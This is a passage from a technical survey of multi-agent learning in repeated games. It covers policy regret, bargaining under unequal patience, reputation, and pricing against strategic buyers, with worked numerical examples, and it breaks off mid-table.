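The 2012 paper also shows how to keep policy regret low when the opponent has bounded memory, meaning its behaviour depends only on the player's last m moves. The learner picks an action, repeats it for a batch of rounds, and updates only on the batch's average payoff. With batches of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a cooperative batch that follows a defecting one yields −1 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, an average of 1.97. A defecting batch that follows a cooperative one yields 3 in the first round and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.03. An ordinary no-regret algorithm given only these averages will choose to cooperate, because each batch is long enough to include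 the opponent's reaction.

Longer batches capture more of the opponent's reaction but leave the learner with fewer updates. If the underlying algorithm's regret grows like √T over T rounds, the best batch length is proportional to the cube root of T, and policy regret then grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this means batches of 100 rounds and a total regret of 10,000, compared with 1,000 under √T growth. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm that sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes can achieve slower growth in general.

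Bounded memory is a stronger assumption than it appears. A grim trigger player needs to look only at the last round, because it cooperates if both players cooperated then and defects otherwise. But once it defects, it keeps defecting, so a single defection by the other player affects every later round. After one defecting batch, a cooperative batch against the grim trigger player averages −1 and a defecting batch averages 0, so the batch learner settles on defection.

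Policy regret and external regret can also conflict. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) construct payoffs that depend on the player's last two moves. A player earns 1/2 for repeating a move a third time, 1 for switching after two identical moves, and 0 if its last two moves differed. Always repeating one move is the best long-run plan, but it has an external regret of about 1/2 per round because, with the past held fixed, switching would have earned 1 instead of 1/2. Any player with low external regret in this game earns almost nothing. Tit-for-tat creates the same conflict in the donation game.

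In the 2018 paper, Arora and colleagues argue that such cases may not arise when the opponent also pursues its own payoff. They consider two players that use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves barely changes its choices. Most natural no-regret algorithms are stable, and when two stable no-regret algorithms play each other, both have low external regret and low policy regret.

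In the donation game, however, these players defect against each other. A player with no external regret defects nearly always, even against a partner that always cooperates, so cooperating with it would earn about −1 per round. Neither player could therefore have done better with another fixed action, but both would have earned 2 per round if both had used algorithms that reward cooperation.

Arora and colleagues also define a policy equilibrium, which describes the outcomes that players without policy regret can reach. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but the converse is false. In the donation game, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate forever are in a policy equilibrium that has no such counterpart, because either would get 0 per round after switching to permanent defection. Players without policy regret can therefore cooperate, but having no policy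 regret does not favour cooperation over mutual defection.

### Disappointment: comparing whole strategies

A benchmark of fixed actions can be too weak when the partner is learning. Suppose the partner learns to exploit unconditional cooperators but also learns to cooperate with anyone who rewards cooperation. Always cooperating earns close to −1 per round and always defecting earns close to 0. A player who always defects therefore has almost no policy regret against this benchmark, even though tit-for-tat could have earned nearly 2 per round once the partner had learned to cooperate.

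Crandall's measure, disappointment, compares the player with the best strategy from a chosen set, which can include strategies that react or learn. Like policy regret, it takes the partner's reactions into account. For a given partner and set, the benchmark is constant, so an algorithm has lower disappointment exactly when it earns more. A player can't calculate its disappointment during play because it doesn't know how the partner would have reacted to strategies the player never used. Experimenters can calculate it by running the partner again against those strategies.

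Crandall measured the disappointment of four algorithms against twelve opponents in ten games. S usually did best, and its disappointment averaged about 0.05 against a copy of itself, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. None of the four reached low disappointment within 1,000 rounds against the reinforcement learners. He also describes an addition to such algorithms that substantially reduces their disappointment.

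### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu and colleagues define a similar measure for repeated games in general. Let π₁, …, π_T be the history-dependent strategies that the player uses in successive rounds, and let σ₁, …, σ_T be those of the other players. Let J(π, σ) be the player's expected total payoff over T rounds. Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret, is

max over π̂ in C of J(π̂, σ) − J(π, σ)

where C is the set of alternative strategy sequences allowed in the comparison. The alternative π̂, called the comparator, may react to the opponents and change over time.

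The main example is a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, with 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Two players with no external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6, but each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because always defecting against the partner's recorded cooperation would have earned 1. Their RP-Regret is at most 0.4 in total, however many rounds they play. The only profitable change is to defect in the last round, because the partner answers any earlier defection with one that loses the player more than the first gained. In the running game, the corresponding total is 1.

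But two players that defect unconditionally also have no RP-Regret. Neither would start cooperating if the other did, so neither could earn more with a different strategy. As with the folk theorem, players can have no RP-Regret in both good and bad outcomes.

The definition also treats an opponent's reactions under its current strategy differently from its learning. The comparison includes any retaliation that the strategy σ_t prescribes after a defection. But if the opponent learns by replacing σ_t with σ_(t+1) at a policy update, the comparison keeps the same sequence of strategies, even though a different history might have led to different updates. The measure may therefore leave out what the opponent learns. Other approaches include this learning, such as Stackelberg regret, which lets the partner adapt to a strategy the player commits to, and learning equilibrium, in which no designer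 gains by deploying a different learning algorithm.

### Limits on memory and on the comparator

RP-Regret can't stay low without restrictions on the comparator, the alternative strategy against which the player is measured. Liu and colleagues show this with a game in which the player guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show. In each round the opponent picks the side that the player is less likely to guess, so the player is wrong at least half the time. A comparator that can change freely from round to round guesses correctly every time. To keep regret low, the total change in the comparator over T rounds must therefore grow more slowly than T.

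Limiting how often the comparator changes strategy is not enough if it has perfect memory, because a single strategy can count the rounds from the length of the history and prescribe the right guess for each one. Opponents with perfect memory are also a problem because they can make every later payoff depend on the player's first move.

For most of their results, Liu and colleagues assume that memory fades. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history can be at most 1/(1 − λ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where λ is a constant below 1 that measures how slowly memory fades. This condition rules out exact tit-for-tat, the strategy in their main example, because it cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others.

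They propose three algorithms:

- The oracle method assumes access to a solver for hard, non-convex optimisation problems. It shows that low RP-Regret is achievable in principle, but running it may be impractical.
- The local method measures the gain from changing the strategy in one round at a time and moves the strategy in the direction that increases payoff. Each step is a simple calculation, although the error bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds remembered.
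- The Markov-game method treats the last M rounds as the situation the players are in. It chooses how often each situation and pair of moves should occur, because the average payoff is a linear function of those frequencies. It requires opponents that change their strategies slowly.

The local method's guarantee requires λ ≤ 1/8 for two players. A partner's probability of cooperating can then differ by at most 1/15 between any two histories. In the donation game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and can raise the partner's expected contribution in the next round by at most 3 × 1/15 = 0.2. Later effects shrink quickly and are too small to offset the rest of the loss. The guarantee therefore covers only partners against whom defecting is the best reply at every discount factor.

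The Markov-game method can handle a more responsive partner, provided the partner has a fixed memory length and plays every action with some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player that occasionally makes a random move qualifies. The number of rounds the method needs grows with the fourth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the average regret takes about sixteen times as many rounds, even if the total change in strategies stays the same.

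Liu and colleagues tested the local method in a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 1 each for hunting the stag together, 0.5 each for hunting hares, 0.8 for a lone hare hunter and 0.1 for a lone stag hunter. They ran 10,000 trials of 100,000 updates each, from random starting strategies and with memories of one, two or three rounds. Minimising the local measure led the players to hunt the stag more often. This result is useful for choosing between equilibria, since hunting the stag is the better choice in a single round only if the partner does so with probability above 2/3. But hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium of the single-round game, so the experiment does not test whether the method can sustain cooperation when defection is always better in the present round.

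### Mistakes that a learner cannot undo

Some opponents make low policy regret impossible. Suppose a partner in the donation game either cooperates unconditionally or plays grim trigger. These strategies look identical until the player defects, so the player can distinguish them only by defecting. If the partner is playing grim trigger, that one defection ends the partner's cooperation for all later rounds.

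Suppose the player first defects after a fraction s of the T rounds. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the player misses 1 per round before defecting, for an average policy regret of s. If the partner plays grim trigger, the player loses 2 per round after defecting, for an average of about 2(1 − s). The worst-case regret is smallest at s = 2/3, where it is about 2/3 per round against either partner. Choosing s at random does not help, because the expected regret against each partner depends only on the mean of s.

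Arora and colleagues prove a general version in the 2012 paper. Suppose a learner chooses some action in the first round with probability p above 0. An opponent can impose the maximum loss of 1 in every later round if the learner's first move was that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected policy regret is then at least p per round after the first. Its external regret is 0, because its actions after the first round don't affect its losses.

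Crandall adapts an example from de Farias and Megiddo in which the opponent cooperates for 100 rounds. It then cooperates forever if the player's moves in those rounds matched a secret sequence, and defects forever if they did not. In the donation game, a player that knew the sequence could play it and then earn 3 per round by defecting. A learner without the sequence has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of guessing it, and will almost certainly get no more than 0 per round afterwards.

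These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds against every possible opponent, but they do not rule out doing well against the opponents a learner is likely to meet. A learner is unlikely to meet a password opponent, but grim trigger is a standard strategy, and Q-learners can settle on it, as the previous section described.

Like exploration by Q-learners, occasional mistakes by a grim trigger player make its punishment finite. If it cooperates by accident in 1% of punishment rounds and makes no other mistakes, an opponent that keeps cooperating waits about 100 rounds on average for the punishment to end. Waiting is better than defecting forever only when γ exceeds about 0.98.

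### Why guarantees let γ approach 1

A fixed number of bad rounds matters less to a more patient agent. If exploration reduces total payoff by at most K, it reduces discounted value by at most (1 − γ)K, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Theorists can therefore prove, without calculating K, that a learner does as well in the limit as if it had known its opponent from the start. If exploration permanently lowers the agent's payoffs, the loss in discounted value does not approach 0.

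In the donation game, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in the next round. The net loss in discounted value is (1 − γ)(3γ − 1). Against grim trigger, the net loss is 3γ − 1, without the factor 1 − γ that shrinks as γ approaches 1.

The table also shows when it is worthwhile for a player to test its suspicion that its partner cooperates unconditionally. If the partner might instead be playing tit-for-tat, the player defects once, then cooperates in the next round while it observes the reaction. The player has no reason to return to cooperating after defecting if the alternative is grim trigger.

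| γ | Cost against tit-for-tat | Cost against grim trigger | Minimum probability of an unconditional cooperator if the alternative is tit-for-tat | The same if the alternative is grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 1.70 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 9% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 2% | 66% |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.2% | 67% |

A more patient agent loses less from exploring if its partner forgives mistakes, and more if its partner does not. A theorem about the limit as the discount factor approaches one must therefore exclude irreversible mistakes or compare the learner only with what it can still achieve after making them.

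### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Infra-Bayesian haggling is a proposed learning algorithm whose guarantee depends on this limit. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its opponent. It may fail if none of them is true, which is likely when the opponent is as complex as the learner. An infra-Bayesian learner can use hypotheses that predict the opponent's move in only some situations, and it plans for the worst case in the others.

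In the version with a proof, each hypothesis is a finite machine. For each state and each action by the agent, it lists the moves that the others might make and the state that follows. The value of a hypothesis is the discounted payoff that the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. The agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses and a probability for each, and then proceeds as follows:

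1. Discard every hypothesis that contradicts what has happened so far.
2. Find the remaining hypotheses with the highest value.
3. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to their initial probabilities.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation contradicts it, then return to the first step.

One hypothesis allows the other agents to do anything. No observation can contradict it, so the agent always has at least one hypothesis left. In the donation game, the value of this hypothesis is 0, which a player can guarantee by defecting.

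Two such agents would begin with the hypothesis that the partner always cooperates, which has a value of 3. Both defect and so refute each other's hypothesis. They then haggle by moving on to less favourable hypotheses, in which the partner tolerates exploitation only some of the time, and gradually lowering what they expect to earn.

By Proposition 1, if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's payoff approaches at least the value of that hypothesis as γ approaches 1. The agent always follows a hypothesis that is at least as favourable as the true one. As long as play keeps cycling through the states of the followed hypothesis as predicted, the agent earns roughly what it expected. It can fall well short only in rounds outside such cycles and in rounds that refute a hypothesis. With n hypotheses of at most N states each, there are at most n(N + 1) of these rounds, and their weight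 in the payoff goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A second proposition extends the result to the infinite class of such machines by giving the agent more hypotheses as γ rises.

The proposal avoids the impossibility results because its proof assumes that every hypothesis is resettable, meaning that the agent can return to the starting state from any state. Without this assumption, testing one hypothesis could make the payoffs available under another unreachable. The hypothesis that the partner plays grim trigger is not resettable, so the agent can't include it. If the partner does play grim trigger, the agent's first defection ends cooperation, and the guarantee then provides only the payoff of 0 that the agent can secure by defecting.

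Proposition 1 also does not show that two haggling agents will cooperate. The only hypothesis certain to be true of another haggling agent is the one that allows anything, and its value is 0. The claims about cooperation are conjectures supported by informal arguments. One is that if a game has a single Pareto-optimal outcome (one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off), the agents will almost surely reach it when their hypotheses can have enough states. Another is that play in any two-player game will settle either near a Pareto-optimal outcome or in a pattern where one agent gets only what it could have guaranteed itself.

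The informal argument uses password hypotheses, under which the partner starts to cooperate after the agent makes a particular sequence of moves. If both agents complete a password at the same time, both begin to cooperate and neither sees evidence against its hypothesis. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result would depend on how quickly each agent lowers its expectations. Similar agents might reach steady cooperation, while an agent with much less ambitious hypotheses might settle for a far lower payoff than its partner gets. With three or more players, coalitions can form, and even the informal argument does not lead to an efficient outcome.

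### What the limit means at γ = 0.95

A limit theorem guarantees that the error falls below any chosen tolerance when γ is close enough to 1, but without a rate of convergence, we can't tell whether γ = 0.95 is close enough.

The proof for haggling gives some idea of the rate. An agent with ten hypotheses of up to four states each may fall well short in 50 rounds. If those rounds come first, they carry 92% of the total weight at γ = 0.95, but only 5% at γ = 0.999. The argument for cooperation requires an even more patient agent. If one guess in ten is a password hypothesis and hypotheses have up to ten states, the agent tries a new password about every 100 rounds. At γ = 0.95, the rounds after the 100th carry less than 1% of the weight.

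Explicit regret bounds are also uninformative over short horizons. Arora and colleagues derive a bound for a batch version of Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm that uses only the payoffs it receives. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an opponent that remembers one move, the bound's leading term for average policy regret over T rounds is about 4.3/T^(1/3). This exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, for the first 78 rounds, which carry 98% of the weight at a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

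Learners may do much better in practice than these worst-case bounds, but Crandall's experiments suggest that early rounds are still difficult. Against reinforcement learners, the average disappointment of all four algorithms rose quickly over the first 50 to 200 rounds, then fell slowly or levelled off. An agent with γ = 0.95 places most of its weight on the rounds in which disappointment was rising.

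How much this matters depends on what γ represents. If 0.95 was chosen only to make training easier and the designer cares about the long run, the limit is relevant to the designer's goal. But the agent may skip exploration that the designer would want, such as waiting 100 rounds for a grim trigger player to cooperate by accident.

If 0.95 is the probability that the game continues, each relationship lasts 20 rounds on average, and the learner may meet many partners in succession. Defecting against a grim trigger player then lowers the learner's expected total payoff by 37, but it can start again with someone else when the relationship ends. Over many partners, it can estimate the share who cooperate unconditionally and compare it with the 65% in the table. If the partners share reputations, however, an exploratory defection can also lose it the cooperation of future partners.

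## Agents with unequal patience

In the repeated games so far, both players discounted by the same factor. A difference in patience changes how players divide a gain and when each receives a share. It also matters when one player is learning, because a patient partner may give up payoffs now to teach the learner something false.

### Bargaining over a gain

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two players must agree on how to divide a gain of 1. Player 1 proposes a division. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a proposal in the next round, and they alternate until one accepts. Neither receives anything before then. Refusing has no penalty other than the delay, which reduces the value of a share more for the less patient player.

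Let x be player 1's share when it proposes and y player 2's share when it proposes. By refusing, player 2 can get y one round later, which is worth γ₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers γ₂y and keeps the rest. Player 2 reasons the same way when it proposes, so

x = 1 − γ₂y and y = 1 − γ₁x

and solving for x gives

x = (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. The players agree in the first round, so nothing is lost to delay.

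| Proposer's γ | Responder's γ | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When two players bargain, one that loses 1% of value per round of delay gets roughly ten times the share of one that loses 10%. Proposing first matters much less, and the advantage from it disappears as the time between offers shrinks.

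Suppose two players in the donation game bargain over how to play. They both defect until they agree, and their agreement can use a public coin toss in each round to decide who cooperates. If both have γ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 2.05 per round and the other gets 1.85, close to what each would get from mutual cooperation. If the proposer has γ = 0.99 and its partner still has 0.9, the proposer gets 2.45 and its partner 0.66. The more patient proposer defects in about 45% of rounds, while its partner always cooperates. Grim trigger can enforce either agreement at these discount factors.

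The folk theorem allows both of these outcomes and many others. The bargaining model selects a single outcome because it assumes a fixed order of proposals and players who know each other's discount factors. If player 1 doesn't know γ₂, a refusal might come from a patient player or from an impatient one that wants to look patient.

### Paying the impatient player early

Players with different discount factors can also gain by varying how they play over time. Suppose A has γ = 0.9 and B has γ = 0.99, and permanent cooperation is worth 2 to each. If A instead exploits B for 20 rounds and B exploits A in every later round, the plan is worth 2.51 to A and 2.27 to B, because the later rounds carry only 12% of the weight for A but 82% for B. Both prefer this plan to permanent cooperation, although no mixture of the stage game's outcomes gives both players more than 2.

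Lehrer and Pauzner showed in 1999 that such trades usually enlarge the set of payoffs that two players can reach, but that some of them can't be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are. If A kept to the trade, it would receive −1 in every round from round 21 onwards, but it can secure 0 by defecting. B can foresee that A will defect, so it has no reason to accept exploitation in the first 20 rounds.

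A smaller trade does work. A exploits B for 12 rounds, and then a coin toss in each round decides whether both cooperate or B exploits A, so A averages 0.5 and B averages 2.5 in those later rounds. At the start, this trade is worth 2.29 to A and 2.10 to B, more than either would get from permanent cooperation. If any deviation leads to permanent defection, neither player ever gains by deviating.

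Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, find a similar trade between a seller and a more patient buyer. The seller offers one good per round and knows how likely each valuation is, but not which one the buyer has. The seller's best rule is a "big deal", in which the buyer either pays in the first round for the goods from every round or gets nothing.

For example, suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller has γ = 0.9 and the buyer has γ = 0.99. At a constant price of 0.5, half of buyers accept, and the seller's expected discounted revenue is 2.5. A buyer with valuation v values an endless supply at 100v, so the same half would pay 50 for it in advance, which raises the seller's expected revenue to 25. The buyer must be sure that the goods will keep arriving after it pays, and Vanunts and Drutsa assume that the seller is bound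 by the rule it announces. They cite earlier studies in which sellers without such a commitment earn less.

### Reputation with short-sighted partners

A patient player that can't commit in advance may be able to use its reputation instead. *Repeated Incomplete Information Games with Discounting* (Pei, 2021) uses a game in which a long-lived player meets a new, myopic partner in every round. For example, the player could be a firm and its partners could be customers. A customer who trusts the firm gains 1 if the firm honours the trust and loses 1 if it doesn't. The firm gets 0.6 from honouring trust and 1 from betraying it. Without trust, both get 0. A customer therefore trusts the firm only if the firm is at least 50% likely to honour the trust. In a single round the firm would betray a customer's trust, so no customer trusts it.

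Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1989 how a small doubt can change this. Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is of a kind that always honours trust. Suppose also that the firm commits to its conduct in each round before learning whether the customer trusts it, and that later customers can see that conduct either way. A customer refuses only if honourable conduct seems less than 50% likely. Each time a customer refuses and the firm acts honourably anyway, the probability that it is the kind that always honours trust more than doubles. Starting from 1%, this can happen at most six times before the probability passes 50% and customers always trust the firm.

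The firm can therefore secure a payoff of at least 0.6γ⁶ by always being honourable, so no equilibrium can give it less. This bound is 0.32 at γ = 0.9 and 0.56 at γ = 0.99. For a patient firm, it rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the firm.

The argument fails if customers who refuse can't see what the firm would have done, because they then learn nothing and may refuse forever. Reputation also doesn't help against myopic partners in the donation game, because they always defect.

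The partner's patience matters too. Pei describes results by Cripps and Thomas for two long-lived players, one of whom has private information. When both are very patient, equilibria can again produce almost any payoffs that meet certain incentive conditions, so a reputation no longer guarantees a high payoff.

An impatient partner can limit what the patient player gains. If the firm faces one long-lived customer and neither discounts, the firm can average nearly 0.8 by honouring trust only slightly more than half the time. A customer with a discount factor below 0.5 will not knowingly accept a betrayal in return for better treatment later, because it loses 1 now and can gain at most 1 in each later round, so the firm then gets at most 0.6.

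Pei also considers a firm whose customers don't know its cost of honouring trust. If the cost is 0.4, as in the example, a patient firm can get at most 0.6 from myopic customers who know this. If they think the cost might instead be 0.1, the firm can get up to about 0.76. A firm whose cost is 0.1 gains nothing from the uncertainty. In the equilibria that come close to these maximum payoffs, neither the low-cost nor the high-cost firm behaves the same way in every round in which customers might trust it.

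### Buyers who mislead a learning seller

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies sellers of online advertising space who often face a single bidder. In each round the seller posts a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller tries to learn the buyer's valuation from these decisions.

A truthful buyer accepts every price below its valuation. If the buyer instead refuses every price above some tiny amount, a seller using a no-regret algorithm will learn to charge that amount. The seller has no external regret, because no other fixed price would have earned more given those refusals. It has no policy regret either, because the buyer follows a fixed rule and would have refused higher prices regardless of the seller's earlier prices. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which is how much more the best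 fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

In their simplest algorithm, the seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by β, a number below 1, after each refusal. After an acceptance, the price stays the same. Suppose the buyer's valuation is 0.8, β is 0.9 and the price has fallen to 0.73. Accepting yields 0.07 in every round from now on. Refusing once yields nothing now and 0.14 in every later round, so a buyer with γ above about 0.5 refuses.

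In endless play, a buyer with valuation v refuses as long as the price is above

v(1 − γ)/(1 − βγ)

This is v times the proposer's share in Rubinstein's model, with β in place of the proposer's discount factor. A seller that lowers its price slowly gets the same terms as a patient bargainer. The table gives the first price that a buyer with a valuation of 0.8 accepts, with the number of earlier refusals in brackets.

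| Buyer's γ | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 (3) | 0.79 (23) |
| 0.9 | 0.39 (9) | 0.73 (31) |
| 0.99 | 0.07 (25) | 0.40 (91) |

Slower price cuts weaken the buyer's reason to refuse, but the seller waits longer for its first sale. For a game of T rounds, Amin and colleagues set β to √T/(1 + √T), which is about 0.99 for 10,000 rounds. Strategic regret then grows no faster than the buyer's effective horizon times √T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that a broad family of similar algorithms can't do better than √T. It also gives an algorithm outside that family, which deters false refusals and keeps regret within a factor of about log T of the best possible.

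When a buyer's valuation varies at random from round to round, Amin and colleagues have the seller alternate between testing a set of prices and charging the one that did best. Long tests make the estimates more accurate and also discourage lying, because a buyer that wants to distort the result must give up good purchases throughout the test.

### Delaying the learner's response

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to repeated games between a leader and a follower. In each round the leader chooses an action, and the follower sees it and responds. The leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs, but the follower knows the leader's algorithm and maximises its own discounted payoff.

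The applications Haghtalab and colleagues consider include security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker then picks one. An attacker might hit a target it values less, to draw guards away from the one it wants most. The researchers measure the defender's loss by Stackelberg regret, which compares its total payoff with what the best fixed action would have earned against an attacker that always chose its best response for the current round.

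Their remedy is to make the leader wait D rounds before it uses any observation. Misleading the leader in the present round can then change the follower's payoffs only from D rounds later. If the follower can gain at most 1 per round, the discounted total of those gains is at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

A rational follower will not give up more than this in the present round. To keep the sum below a tolerance ε, the leader needs a delay of at least

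D = ln(ε(1 − γ))/ln γ

| Follower's γ | Effective horizon | Delay for ε = 0.1 | Delay for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,206 | 11,508 |

The delay must be several times the follower's effective horizon, but making the tolerance ten times stricter costs comparatively little.

The follower's responses are still only approximately honest. With ε = 0.1, a buyer may refuse a price 0.05 below its valuation. This error shifts the seller's estimate only slightly, but in a security game, an attacker nearly indifferent between two targets may pick either, and the defender's losses at the two may be very different. The leader's algorithm must therefore tolerate the kind of error that arises in its game.

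Delay also slows learning. One general method runs D copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy acts once every D rounds, but this can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better when the buyer's valuation is fixed. The seller keeps a range that must contain the valuation and offers the midpoint as the price. If the first price is 0.5 and the buyer accepts, the seller concludes only that the valuation is at least 0.25, because the buyer may be somewhat dishonest. Each offer removes a quarter of the range rather than half.

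During the delay after each test, the seller charges a price slightly below the bottom of its range for the buyer's valuation, so the buyer has no reason to refuse. Early tests can be rough, so their delays are short. Later delays are longer, but by then the safe price is close to the valuation and the seller loses little revenue by waiting. The revenue lost to delays therefore adds to the revenue lost to testing rather than multiplying it.

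These methods use the follower's γ to set the delay. If γ is unknown, the leader can run several copies of its search with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine the ranges they find. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this works for security games and pricing, with a modest increase in regret.

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, study a follower that can hide more from the leader. The follower has a private type that changes at random each round, and it may misreport this type. The leader never sees the follower's actions and knows neither side's payoff function nor the follower's γ. Wu and colleagues combine a delay with tests that work like a binary search on the reported types. For a fixed γ below 1, the leader's regret grows roughly like √T, ignoring constants.

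A leader that reacts too late can't sustain cooperation in the donation game. If the leader plays grim trigger but reacts D rounds late, a partner that defects gets 3 for D rounds and 0 afterwards, which is worth 3(1 − γ^D). At γ = 0.9, this exceeds the value of cooperating when D is at least 11, so a delay of 44 rounds makes defection the better choice. Making the partner almost myopic helps a seller that wants honest answers, but not a player that wants cooperation. Stackelberg regret doesn't include the loss from failed cooperation, because the partner in its benchmark also defects in every round.

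### When the follower is as patient as the learner

As γ approaches 1, the delay the leader needs grows without bound. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a follower with γ = 0.9999 would need a delay of about 115,000 rounds for ε = 0.1, so the leader would never use anything it observed. In a poster on the same work, Haghtalab and colleagues say that in this limit they can assume nothing about the follower's behaviour.

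Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm there is some valuation at which the seller's strategic regret is at least one-twelfth of the buyer's horizon, the sum of its discount weights over the game. Over 10,000 rounds, with valuations of at most 1, this lower bound is about 8 at γ = 0.99 and about 530 at γ = 0.9999. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the bound is 833 and grows in proportion to the length of the game.

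The proof turns any repeated pricing algorithm into a one-shot auction with the same discounted payoffs for the buyer. No one-shot auction can extract nearly the full valuation from every possible buyer, and repetition doesn't help against a buyer that foresees how the seller will use its answers. The seller can still soon get a good estimate of how the buyer's valuations are distributed if it sets prices at random, regardless of the buyer's answers, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But a buyer that doesn't discount would have answered differently if the seller had planned to use that estimate.

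*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a survey, concludes that the seller can extract the surplus if the buyer is much less patient than the seller. Vanunts and Drutsa find that even a seller that knows how likely each valuation is can't do better than the best constant price when both sides discount equally. If the buyer is less patient, the best prices depend on the buyer's past decisions, and Vanunts and Drutsa had to compute them numerically.

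### Giving an agent more patience than its designer has

In Rubinstein's model, a designer with γ = 0.9 that bargains for itself against an equally patient opponent gets 0.53 of the surplus as first proposer. If it sends an agent with γ = 0.99 and the opponent knows this, the agent gets 0.92. The agreement is immediate, so the designer's own impatience does not reduce its payoff. But the opponent's designer has the same incentive. If both send agents with γ = 0.99, the division returns to about 0.50 each.

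An agent's patience can also make cooperation possible when its partner can see it. A designer with γ = 0.2 is too impatient to sustain cooperation in the donation game. If its agent has γ = 0.9 and a patient partner can verify this, the agent and partner can cooperate, and the designer gets 2 per round instead of 0.

More patience in an agent can harm its designer if the agent trades early payoffs for late ones. In the 12-round agreement described above, the player with γ = 0.99 accepts exploitation first and averages 2.5 afterwards. Suppose this player is an agent whose designer has γ = 0.9. The agent values the agreement at 2.10, but the designer values it at about −0.01, far below the 2 from permanent cooperation. The designer therefore gains from a patient agent when the agent bargains over a payoff that arrives at once or at a constant rate, but may lose when the agent can also choose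 the timing.

These gains depend on the opponent knowing the agent's discount factor. If the partner in the donation game can't observe it, the designer with γ = 0.2 does better by deploying an agent as impatient as itself, because defecting against grim trigger is worth 2.4 to the designer and cooperating is worth 2. A partner that expects this will defect from the start. More generally, if the opponent's strategy stays the same whatever agent the designer deploys, the designer can't do better than to deploy an agent that shares its preferences and best-responds to that strategy. Changing γ might still make an agent easier to train, but it would bring no strategic advantage.

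An opponent that learns from play can respond to a setting it never sees. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each report their payoffs to a regret-minimising agent, which then plays a repeated game for them. The agents don't see each other's reports, but each adapts to the other's moves. In one example, a user has an action that is better whatever the opponent does. With truthful reports, the user's agent learns to play that action and the user gets 2. If the user greatly exaggerates one payoff from the other action, the agent plays that worse action about half the time, and the opponent's agent adapts in a way that raises the user's true payoff to nearly 3.5. If the other user then misreports too, the first user gets nearly 3, and both users still do better than with truthful reports.

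Misreporting can also leave everyone worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms that choose how much to produce, where the market price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2. If both firms report their costs truthfully, each firm's agent learns to produce 1/6, for a profit of 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32. But when both firms misreport, in equilibrium each reports a cost of 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50.

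Users in this model care about their long-run average payoff, so the time that the rival's agent takes to adapt doesn't affect them, but it does affect a firm that discounts future payoffs. Until the rival cuts back, the misreporting firm earns 1/48 per round, which is 1/144 less than with a truthful report. Afterwards it earns 1/288 more than with a truthful report. If the rival adjusts all at once after n rounds, misreporting increases the firm's total discounted payoff only if γⁿ is above 2/3. A firm with γ = 0.99 gains if the rival adapts within 40 rounds, and a firm with γ = 0.9 gains only if it adapts within three.

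## Counting payoffs over the whole course of learning

Besides adjusting an agent's patience or misreporting payoffs to it, a designer can choose its entire learning algorithm, knowing that other agents will learn from what the algorithm does. Comparing algorithms requires an objective that covers the whole learning process, including the rounds before the agents' behaviour settles.

### Learning games and learning equilibria

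*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) uses the following game. The first payoff in each cell goes to the player who picks the row, and the second to the player who picks the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
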